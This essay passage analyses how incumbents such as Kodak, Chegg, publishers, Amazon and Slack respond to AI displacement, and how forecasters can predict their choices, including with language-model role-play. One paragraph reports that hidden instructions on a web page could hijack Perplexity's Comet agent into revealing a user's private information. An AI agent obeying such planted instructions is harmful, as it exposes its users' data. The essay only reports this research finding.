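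A lawsuit can also stop a product before a court rules. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence in May 2020 for copying its material to train an AI legal search engine. Ross closed in January 2021, saying the cost of the case had made it impossible to continue. In February 2025, a judge ruled that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. By then Thomson Reuters had itself adopted the technology by buying another AI legal start-up, Casetext, for $650 million.

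Ross and Anthropic differ mainly in how much money they have. A forecaster should compare the likely cost of a lawsuit, including several years of lawyers' fees, with the entrant's cash. A suit by translators against a small translation app might shut it down. A suit against the company that supplies the app's AI model would probably end in a payment, and translation clients would go on using AI.

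Publishers' behaviour suggests that most want payment. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles, then licensed its articles to Amazon for AI use in 2025. A publisher can reasonably do both, since the threat of a suit raises the price of a licence. But writers and publishers don't always have the same interest, because a licence fee adds to a newspaper's revenue without saving the job of a journalist whose work an AI summary replaces.

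### Platforms that shut out agents

The Citrini essay left out the possibility that companies would block AI agents, as Amazon had already done. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and buy things. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed in 2024 to stop sending agents to Amazon's site, then resumed with Comet and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. When Amazon blocked it, Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

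Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a shopper should have the shopper's rights. It accused Amazon of wanting people to keep looking at advertisements. This is plausible, since Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024 and an agent doesn't buy on impulse. Amazon could cite security concerns, because in August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, had shown that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack Comet's agent and make it reveal a user's private information.

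But Amazon doesn't object to agents in general. It had been testing its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites on a shopper's behalf, and some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Security alone doesn't easily explain all of this.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. She reasoned that the shopper's permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the order. The dispute matters beyond shopping because banks, airlines and delivery apps also keep their services behind a login. If the platform's permission is required, any of these companies can decide which agents its customers may use. The agents in the Citrini essay would face no such barrier if the customer's permission were enough.

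A company can also restrict its data without going to court. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms to stop other companies from copying its customers' messages in bulk. It limited many outside apps to one request a minute and 15 messages per request, so reading a million messages would take about 46 days. AI search companies that index all of a firm's documents could no longer properly index its Slack messages, although those messages belonged to the firm. Slack said it was protecting customers' data, and it was also selling its own AI search.

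Later that year Slack opened a new connection that lets approved AI products search messages without keeping a copy. Slack had moved from excluding AI companies to deciding how they get access, and Salesforce took a similar approach when it explored usage charges inside ChatGPT. Under this approach customers can use AI products, but the platform keeps its position and AI companies depend on its terms.

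Blocking AI agents suits companies that customers can't easily leave. Smaller shops have more to gain from letting agents in, and in September 2025 Etsy began letting people buy from its sellers inside ChatGPT. If enough shops do the same, a platform that blocks agents could lose the customers it was trying to keep. Forecasters can look for early signs by checking whether an incumbent's closest rivals have let agents in.

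### What politicians talk about

Unions and professions that want help from the state need politicians who will give it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied what members of 33 national parliaments said about AI and work between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched 1.5 million speeches for AI-related terms and used a language model to classify the 19,411 matches, checking a sample by hand. Of these, about 5,300 dealt with AI and work.

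By 2026 the subject still accounted for only about 0.6% of speeches, up from 0.2% in 2023. Of the responses politicians mentioned, 55.2% were about encouraging AI through investment and support for firms, 21.8% were about regulation and restriction, 20.6% were about training, and only 2.3% were about compensation for workers.

Parties disagreed most about whether AI threatened workers. Radical-left parties described it as a threat in around nine in ten of their speeches that took a view, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86% of theirs. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for it. Governing parties were also keener on AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology.

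This makes a broad national restriction on AI at work look unlikely in most of these countries for now. The politicians who want one are mostly on the radical left, and the people in power lean the other way. The low figure for compensation is bad news for workers who hope the state will make up their losses, and it may push them to try to block AI instead.

But speeches are a poor guide to narrow rules. The "regulation and restriction" category includes limits on workplace surveillance and rights to an explanation, which don't protect jobs. A profession's most valuable protection may be a payment rule that no member of parliament mentions. Illinois passed its therapy law unanimously, so an issue that generally divides parties can unite them when it concerns patients and a respected profession.

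### Voters against data centres

Opposition to data centres has more popular support. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

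These voters aren't the incumbents that displacement forecasts are about, since a household worried about its electricity bill isn't about to lose its work to AI. Some may also dislike AI or fear for their jobs, but a vote on a data centre doesn't show whether they opposed it for those reasons or because of the price of power. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres, in a bill that addresses both jobs and electricity prices.

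Local votes against data centres have probably had little effect on the use of AI so far. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, and a translation agency's clients can reach a data centre anywhere. If refusals became common enough to make computing scarce, they would raise the price of AI for everyone and delay displacement in many occupations. Citadel Securities' argument about expensive computing would then be more persuasive. The amount of planned capacity that companies cancel, rather than move, would indicate whether this is happening.

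### AI developers ask for favourable rules too

AI developers threaten translators as new entrants, but the biggest developers are incumbents in the AI market. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the US government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

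Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Altman added that the companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting. Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued all four companies, arguing that an agreement to improve more slowly would make the subscriptions worth less. They said they objected to a private deal, not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

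The Trump administration rejected the idea, calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's narrow waiver. The scope matters because an exemption for sharing safety information would restrict competition much less than one for agreeing on a pace of development.

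Both accounts of the motive are reasonable. The companies had growing concerns about AI escaping human control, and a firm that slows down alone loses customers to the others, so an agreement may be the only way for any of them to slow down. But an agreed slowdown would also spare the leaders an expensive race, and smaller rivals could find it hard to meet rules written around the leaders' practices. The companies would want the rules to cover everyone for either reason. Accepting outside inspection, or limits that restrict them more than they restrict newcomers, would be better evidence of a safety motive.

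The government also had reasons beyond competition to object, since Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

A coordinated slowdown would affect displacement forecasts more widely than anything radiologists or dockworkers could do, because it would hold back the capability that all the forecasts depend on. But it would affect only future models. AI companies would still have good reason to sell their existing ones, and a model that can already translate two thirds of an agency's documents could take over that work without improving.

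## Judging when resistance fails or comes too late

Google, Best Buy and the dockworkers all responded to a threat and kept most of what they had. A sceptic can accept these cases and still give incumbents' responses little weight. A company can adopt the new technology and still shrink if that technology destroys the profit the company was trying to protect. AI may also improve too fast for most incumbents to respond in time. Kodak and the homework service Chegg are good tests of the first argument because both adopted the new technology and tried many other responses.

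### Kodak sold digital cameras at a loss

Kodak usually appears in this debate, including in the Citrini essay, as a company that ignored a new technology. It built the first digital camera in 1975, but its managers supposedly failed to see what digital would do to film. Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its digital division, rejects that story in *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. He writes that senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film and put the new business in a separate division, free of the film side's habits. King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) reports that Christensen, who recommended this arrangement to threatened firms, worked with Kodak on its plan and praised how the company carried it out.

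In 2005 Kodak was the top seller of digital cameras in the US, with 21.3% of the market, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018). But in 2001 it had been losing $60 on each one it sold.

Kodak had always made its money on film. It sold cameras cheaply so that people would keep buying film, on which its gross margin was close to 70%, according to the University of Cambridge. Film was also very hard to make. Workers coated a plastic base with up to 24 layers of chemicals, then cut and packed it, all in the dark, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. A digital camera needed no film, and a good engineer could build one from parts anyone could buy. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) explain in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* that by the time worldwide sales of digital cameras reached a million a year in 1999, so many companies had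 entered the market that falling prices left little profit for any of them.

Kodak had little to gain from winning the digital camera market, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 households each buy ten $5 rolls of film a year, and 70 of them buy Kodak's. At a 70% margin, Kodak earns $35 a year from each of the 70, or $12,250 in total over five years. All 100 then switch to digital, and each buys one $200 camera that lasts five years and earns its maker $20. If Kodak sells to 28 of them, enough to lead the market, it earns $560, less than 5% of what it earned from film. Even if it sold to all 100, it would earn only $2,000.

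Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a threatened monopolist will outspend its challenger assumes that the winner can keep a monopoly. No company could monopolise digital cameras, because none could keep rivals out. King advises managers to "calculate the value of winning" before fighting for a market, and forecasters should do the same before counting an incumbent's adoption of a new technology in its favour.

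The decline of film also raised Kodak's costs. Its factories could make film cheaply only in huge batches, and yearly sales of one type fell below a single batch. Kodak couldn't make several years' supply at once because film expires. Shops, which had made large profits from developing photos, no longer had much reason to favour Kodak. Sony and other newcomers sold their cameras through electronics shops and didn't need Kodak's network of chemists and grocers.

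Kodak tried many other strategies too. It spent 12 years developing an office copier and paid $5.1 billion for a drug company in 1988, then sold both businesses between 1994 and 1996 to concentrate on photography. In 1995 it asked the US government to act against barriers to its film in Japan, but a World Trade Organization panel rejected the case, which was aimed at Fujifilm rather than digital cameras. It later spent heavily to compete with HP, Canon and Epson in inkjet printers, and failed there as well. When Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, it said digital businesses had brought in about 75% of its 2011 revenue. *The Kodak Bankruptcy* (Gervase and O'Brient, 2012) attributes the filing partly to the cost of that transformation.

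Kamal Munir, a Cambridge academic who studied Kodak for over a decade, disputes Shih's account. He thinks Kodak's executives dismissed digital for too long and that the film side kept pressuring the digital division because it took sales from a more lucrative product. Shih was one of Kodak's managers and has an obvious interest in defending them. But Munir also told the *Financial Times* in 2006 that digital photography would become a commodity, so he and Shih agree that it offered poor profits, though they disagree about how well the managers responded.

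Fujifilm is the best argument that Kodak could have done better. It made some digital cameras, but it also used its skill with thin chemical films to make products such as coatings for flat-panel displays. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, and only about 5% of that came from digital cameras. Kodak had owned a large chemicals company but spun it off in 1994, which looked sensible at the time. A forecast that film would collapse was right about both companies' main product but did not predict how Fujifilm would fare. Most of Kodak's workers still lost their jobs, as its workforce fell from over 145,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 20,000 when it went bankrupt.

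### Chegg changed its product, cut costs and sued

Chegg sold students step-by-step answers to homework questions, with plans starting at about $16 a month in 2023. Its main asset was an archive of tens of millions of answers written by experts. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a new answer to almost any question for free.

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Chegg announced CheggMate, a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was hurting its growth in new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day. Chegg then dropped CheggMate as a separate product and put AI answers into its main service. It cut 23% of its staff in June 2024, 21% in November 2024, 22% in May 2025 and 45% in October 2025. If nobody had joined or left in between, those cuts would have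 removed about three quarters of the workforce.

Chegg sued Google on February 24, 2025. It argued that publishers had let Google index their pages in return for visitors, and that Google was now forcing them to supply material for AI Overviews, which sent fewer visitors back. According to ThePrint, Chegg claimed this broke the rule against making one deal conditional on another. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, later brought a similar case.

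Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Chegg's and Penske's antitrust cases against Google over AI search on September 30, 2026. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that the companies had shown only that they expected traffic from Google, and that Mehta wrote "an expectation is not an agreement". PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reports that Mehta had some sympathy for publishers but thought antitrust law was no substitute for legislation. It also describes a pilot in which Google pays roughly 100 publishers for contributions to its AI products, so some publishers may get money without winning in court.

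Chegg's third-quarter results come from EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). The "skilling" business sells job training and language lessons. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and several other costs.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from academic services | $60.2 million | $30.0 million |
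| Revenue from skilling | $17.6 million | $16.4 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $13.3 million | $5.4 million |
| Net loss | $17.5 million | $4.7 million |

Chegg's total revenue was $46.5 million, down 72% from $164.7 million in the same quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Revenue was already falling by about 4% a year then, so AI doesn't explain quite all of the drop. By the definition used for displacement forecasts, AI has displaced Chegg as a homework service.

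The company is still operating, with $43.6 million in cash and investments, and has paid off its convertible debt. In September it launched Internships.com, a site to help students become employable, which 100,000 people had visited by November 3. The visitor count doesn't show how many people bought anything, so, as with C3.ai's new product, a forecaster needs customer numbers before giving the site much weight. If academic revenue halves again over the next year and skilling revenue falls another 6%, skilling will be the larger business.

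Each of Chegg's responses had a different weakness. Adopting AI gave students little that they couldn't get directly from the same models, since OpenAI supplied GPT-4 to Chegg while also offering ChatGPT to Chegg's customers. Cutting staff reduced the losses but gave nobody a reason to subscribe. The lawsuit could at best have recovered some visitors from Google, but not the students who went straight to a chatbot. Chegg also had less time than most firms. A software company can keep customers for years because they find it hard to leave, but Chegg's students graduate, so it has to win new ones every autumn.

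So the sceptic's first argument has some merit. In both cases, the new technology let many companies cheaply supply something that had been scarce, good film or a worked answer. An incumbent in that position can adopt the technology competently and still lose most of its income. But two failures can't show how often this happens, and I don't expect it to happen usually when the new technology doesn't make the incumbent's product plentiful. Google also adopted AI under pressure, and its search revenue grew, because advertisers still wanted to reach its users.

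### Forecasters who expected too little of AI

Good evidence supports the argument from speed. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

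Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Sales also ran ahead. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two had reached $100 billion by July. (Todd's own guess for revenue, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may turn out too high.)

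These forecasts were about what AI can do and how much of it AI companies sell, so they are strong evidence that entrants are moving fast but little evidence of how incumbents fare. A forecaster who used the 2025 expert consensus to estimate an entrant's progress should predict earlier dates.

Even the revenue figures don't show who lost. Suppose a client pays the translation agency $100 for a document. If the client pays an AI company $10 instead, the agency earns nothing. If the agency pays the AI company $10, checks the result and charges the client $60, the AI company still earns $10, but the agency keeps its client. Some of the $100 billion also pays for work that nobody did before, such as software that was too expensive to write.

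Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This only weakly supports the view that incumbents will hold on, because economy-wide totals are too coarse to show the loss of a company like Chegg, and the effects may still come later.

The most useful lesson from Todd's scoring may be that incumbents, like the forecasters, presumably underestimated how quickly AI would improve. An agency that planned in August 2025 for AI to reach some level in 2030 would have thought it had over four years to retrain its staff. If AI reached that level in September 2026, as it nearly did on FrontierMath, the agency had only 13 months, and an otherwise good plan may have been too slow.

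### How long a response takes

New AI models arrive much faster than most responses by incumbents take effect. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 that December, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months apart on average, and customers can also switch to other developers' models in between.

| Response | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers' contract | 5 months from strike to ratification | Limits on automation until 2030 |
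| Google's AI answers in search | 18 months from ChatGPT's release to all US users | Search revenue kept growing |
| Chegg's suit against Google | 19 months | Dismissed |
| Newspaper publishers' suit against Google | Over 2 years | Dismissed |
| New York's limit on hired cars | 3 years from the first attempt | Passed after most of the damage |
| US government's search case against Google | Nearly 5 years | No breakup |

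(The newspaper case began in 2023 and ended on March 20, 2026, according to PPC Land.)

The last case is unusual because it helped an incumbent. The government sued Google in 2020 over its search monopoly. By the time Judge Mehta ruled on a remedy in September 2025, generative AI had "changed the course of this case", according to the ruling, quoted in Fortune (2025). He decided that chatbots might become serious rivals to Google and that the court should mostly let the market work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). When a case takes years, the market can change before the court rules, and that can help either side.

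Incumbents don't have to redo every response each time a model improves, so simply comparing how long a response takes with how often new models appear is too harsh on them. By that comparison, Chegg's 19-month lawsuit lasted almost four generations of models, at five months each. Whether a response has to be redone depends on what it relies on. If a translation agency advertises that its translators catch the legal terms that AI gets wrong, the next model may make the advertisement untrue. But a rule that a certified human must sign official documents applies to every future model without amendment, and so does the agency's promise to pay for errors. A forecaster can sort responses this way and heavily discount those that rely on a current weakness of AI.

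### What a delay is worth

An incumbent that only delays an entrant can still win if the entrant runs out of money first, as Ross Intelligence did after Thomson Reuters sued it. Delay can also give the incumbent time to try another business. Chegg's cuts didn't save its homework service, but clearing its debt gave the company that time. Kodak had obligations to a much larger workforce and couldn't do the same outside bankruptcy.

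The other reply to the argument from speed is that incumbents can use the faster models too. If an agency has already built its work around a model, a better one improves its service on the day of release, but its rivals get the same model that day. Suppose the AI cost of a document falls from $10 to $1. If clients can choose among 20 agencies with the same model, competition will pass most of the $9 on to them, and each agency will keep only what clients pay for its checking and its guarantee. Fast progress therefore helps adopters keep their customers more than their margins. Kodak had the same trouble when digital cameras got cheaper and better.

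The argument that incumbents respond too slowly should get the most weight in a forecast where an incumbent hasn't yet adopted AI, sells mainly on price and relies on a slow legal process. It applies much less to an incumbent with a working AI product and a guarantee that clients value.

### Signs that resistance is failing

In an ongoing case, the clearest sign that resistance is failing is that customers leave even when the incumbent matches the entrant's price. Suppose the agency offers to match the AI service's price on routine documents for 40 clients who are considering leaving. If 30 stay, price was the problem, and the agency can work out how long it can afford the discount. If only five stay, the others are leaving for another reason, perhaps speed, and cutting the price further won't help.

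Displacement usually slows new sign-ups before it drives away existing customers. Rosensweig's warning in May 2023 was about new subscribers, and Chegg's third-quarter revenue that year was only 4% lower than a year before. A forecaster who waited for revenue to fall sharply would have waited until 2024 or 2025.

Profits can make a declining company look healthier than it is. Chegg's net loss shrank by almost three quarters in the year its academic revenue halved, because it had laid off so many people. Year-on-year growth rates can also mislead. Chegg's revenue fell 50.7% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026), and 40% in the third. The decline seems to be slowing, but revenue still fell 10% between those two quarters, and Chegg expects a further drop of about 16% in the fourth,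 which used to be its busiest.

Complementary assets often lose value before the loss appears in the company's accounts. Forecasters can look for earlier signs among the people who used to need the asset. Kodak's retailers became happy to buy Fujifilm's paper and chemicals, and students stopped needing an archive of answers. For the agency, an early sign would be clients asking for their past translations in a format that another system can load. Forecasters can also look at what others will pay to license the asset, but rising licence income is ambiguous, since Linotype earned money from its fonts by handing them to Adobe.

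People tend to get around a protective rule before it is repealed. New York's taxi owners never lost their exclusive right to street hails, but the price of a medallion collapsed as passengers moved to apps. So a forecaster should check not only whether a rule is in force but also how much of the work is still done under it, for example what share of official documents arrives with a certified translator's signature. Incumbents that stop asking for a ban and start asking for compensation may have concluded that they can't win, although some, such as publishers, have wanted payment from the start.

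Losing its best staff is a weaker sign that an incumbent is failing, because people leave for many reasons and layoffs distort the figures. It helps to know who left voluntarily, where they went and whether customers followed. If the two translators who handle an agency's pharmaceutical filings resign and those clients follow within months, the clients were loyal to the translators, and the agency's name was worth less than its owner thought.

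## Turning expected responses into a forecast

A forecaster may know roughly what a price cut or a lobbying campaign would do for the translation agency without knowing which one its owner will choose. Most people try to predict the choice by thinking hard about the owner's position or by asking an expert. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested how well these methods work on conflicts that had already ended.

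### Predicting the incumbent's choice

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, every participant got a short neutral description and chose from the same list of three to six decisions that the parties might have reached.

Some students read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same, using whatever theory they found helpful. Green emailed 558 game theorists and got predictions from 21. Other students acted out the conflict, a method researchers call simulated interaction. Each read a brief for one character, then the description, and then met the students playing the other characters. They improvised, usually for an hour or less, and the decision they reached counted as the group's forecast.

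| Conflict | Guessing at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand money from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a commercial partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and owners split revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board decides what to do about a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
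| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

(The figures show the share of forecasts that matched the real decision.)

Game theorists forecast more accurately than the role-plays only in the drug company case, where the role-players all played members of the same board and nobody played the consumers. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting scholar at the Wharton School, excluded that case and found that game theorists were right 28% of the time, the same as random guessing, compared with 61% for the role-plays.

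Green later added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports that, across eight conflicts, 62% of 105 forecasts from simulated interaction were right, compared with 31% of 102 from game theorists and 32% of 357 from students using their own judgement.

In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts using judgement alone with 169 by students and found that neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

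Green and Armstrong (2011) found in *Role Thinking* that imagining the other side's point of view didn't improve people's forecasts of nine conflicts either, whereas groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The gain therefore seems to come from the interaction. A student playing the agency's owner has to answer a client who threatens to leave, and may give in or refuse when a calm observer wouldn't expect it.

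A cheaper method, structured analogies, makes better use of experts. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar they are, and matches each outcome to one of the possible decisions. Someone else then uses a fixed rule to turn these lists into a forecast, so the expert can't ignore an inconvenient case. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts using this method were right 45% of the time. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) reported 46%, and 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

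### How far to trust these results

Armstrong argued that the design of the 2002 study favoured the game theorists. The game theorists were volunteers, had no time limit, and each made about five forecasts, so they could learn from one case to the next. Many of the students were a captive audience in a class. If Armstrong is right, the advantage of role-playing is larger than the study suggests.

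But nearly all of this evidence comes from two people who believe in the method. Armstrong and colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the six original conflicts. Armstrong also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers, because Armstrong expected reviewers to reject such an unwelcome finding. Armstrong was open about this and asked someone who favoured game theory to repeat the work. The 105 forecasts also cover only eight conflicts, so they are closer to eight observations than to 105.

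The bigger worry is that displacement forecasts often involve different kinds of questions from the ones Green tested. Green's conflicts involved a few people with a lot at stake, which is true of a firm's board or a union negotiation but not of 100,000 translators each deciding whether to retrain. Green's lists of possible decisions also always included the actual one, whereas a forecaster writing a list for a live case may leave out the option the incumbent chooses. And a role-play predicts what an incumbent will decide, not whether the decision will work. A perfect simulation of Kodak's board would have predicted that Kodak would sell digital cameras, but not that it would lose money on them.

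Even so, the method has been better than judgement in every conflict Green and Armstrong tried, and it doesn't take much work. Green estimated that an experienced person needs about a week to write a good description. Ten role-plays with six students each would add the equivalent of about ten hours of expert time.

For the agency, students could play the owner, the senior translator, a large client's purchasing manager, the AI service's salesperson and the head of the trade association. Their options might be to carry on as before, offer a better service, cut prices, or seek a legal barrier.

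Suppose ten groups choose these options two, three, three and two times. Ten groups are a small sample and may all share the same mistake, so the forecaster can correct the raw shares by adding one imaginary vote to each option, which gives 21%, 29%, 29% and 21%. If all ten groups had chosen the price cut, the same rule would give it 79% rather than 100%.

The less common role-play outcomes are worth keeping in the forecast. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. People using their own judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, while 42% of role-plays ended that way. The most common prediction was still an agreement, but the contract was cancelled. A manager who saw the 42% figure would have had a reason to prepare for a cancellation.

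The results also have to reach somebody who will believe them. The New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy had its executives role-play rival generating companies after the government split up the state-owned generator. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what the executives thought sensible that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

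### When language models play the parties

A forecaster could have language models act out the agency's dispute a thousand times for less than it would cost to have ten groups of students do it, but research from 2026 suggests that the results might all be wrong in the same way.

In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five AI agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would settle whatever remained. Agents without structured notes failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. The models' reasoning mode made some negotiations look livelier, but none of the 135 runs with it ended in agreement. When agents kept notes on who had conceded what, they agreed nearly every time in some set-ups. Real negotiations of this kind in the US reach full consensus in about a third of cases, so the simulations aren't a good source of probabilities, with or without notes.

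Other simulations have found different biases. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games, and none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. But in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models mostly justified their choices in cooperative terms. They chose the same action as MBA students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions and 16 to 33% in the second round. Nobody compared the students' choices with real events, so the students weren't necessarily right. A forecaster who simulates a price war could therefore get a ruthless or a conciliatory incumbent depending on the set-up.

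Price cuts need particular care in simulations. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that models setting prices can easily keep them above the competitive level, depending on how companies deploy the models and which competitors they face. A simulated agency might therefore keep its prices high when a real owner who was losing clients would cut them.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of having a separate player represent each party. The researchers asked models which groups would gain or lose from 153 AI policies. One model answering for all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than separate models playing each group. Letting the separate models talk to each other gave no consistent improvement. Green found the opposite with people, though the task was different and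 the models in this study were old, including GPT-3.5.

Le and colleagues also found that 16 past cases with known outcomes improved the predictions in eight of nine set-ups, which fits the evidence for structured analogies. Detailed descriptions of the parties made one model's predictions much worse. Agents took up an action 5.8% of the time when nobody mentioned it, 35.5% after another agent argued for it, and 40.5% when the prompt named it as an option. The forecaster's list of possible moves can therefore change what a simulated incumbent does.

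Newer models still struggle to predict other people's moves. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the next board exactly in 40.5% of cases when it had every player's orders, and in 7.5% when it had only one player's. A smaller model trained on past games fell from 65.1% to 20.8%. Larger models and longer histories did little to close the gap. On the turns with the most interaction, no model beat the assumption that the other players would do nothing, which was right only 1.9% of the time. Predicting the whole board is a strict test, because one misplaced army counts as a failure, but the drop in accuracy shows how much the outcome depends on the other players.

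Models seem to be better at reproducing what one manager thinks. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's forecasts track the expectations a firm's finance chief gives in a survey, and that they do so more closely when the model has more information about the firm. The link was weaker for expectations about the firm's own revenue. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), simulated chief executives showed some of the patterns found in human moral judgement, but more weakly. Their answers also varied between runs unless the prompt specified a full set of traits. Neither result is about decisions in a conflict.

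For now, a forecaster can use a model to find past cases, draft the roles and suggest moves that the list has missed. Anyone who wants to use its simulations as probabilities should first run them on about twenty past conflicts that the model is unlikely to know, and count how often it predicts the outcome correctly.

### How long the response lasts

If a response only delays the entrant, the forecaster needs to know how long the delay will last. The numbers in the calculation below are illustrative, and any real case would need its own.

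Suppose that for difficult documents, such as pharmaceutical filings, the AI service offers clients half the agency's value for money, including the cost of correcting its mistakes, and that its value for money improves by 40% a year. If the agency doesn't improve, the service catches up when 0.5 × 1.4^t reaches 1, which takes 2.1 years.

With responses, the time is

t = ln[1 / (r × (1 − c))] / ln[(1 + e) / (1 + i)]

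where r is the entrant's value for money today as a share of the incumbent's, c is the incumbent's price cut, e and i are the yearly improvements of the entrant and the incumbent, and ln is the natural logarithm. A price cut of 25% gives clients a third more for their money, which is why c appears in the gap to close. If i is as large as e, the entrant never catches up.

| What the agency does | AI service improves 40% a year | AI service quadruples every year |
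|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |
| Improves 15% a year | 3.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Improves 15% a year and cuts prices 25% | 5.0 years | 0.8 years |

The same two responses gain the agency almost three years against the slower entrant and less than four months against the faster one. So the forecaster's estimate of the entrant's speed matters more than anything about the agency. Because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI, it makes sense to run the formula with both the expected rate and a faster one.

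If the two speeds are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the service catches up within a year and a 50% chance that it takes about five years. This forecast is more useful than the average of 5.0 and 0.8 years, which is 2.9, because the service doesn't catch up at 2.9 years in either case.

The table assumes that the agency responds today. If it waits a year, the slower entrant catches up after 4.3 years instead of 5.0. The faster entrant passes the agency after six months, and a 25% price cut at the end of the year wouldn't close the gap.

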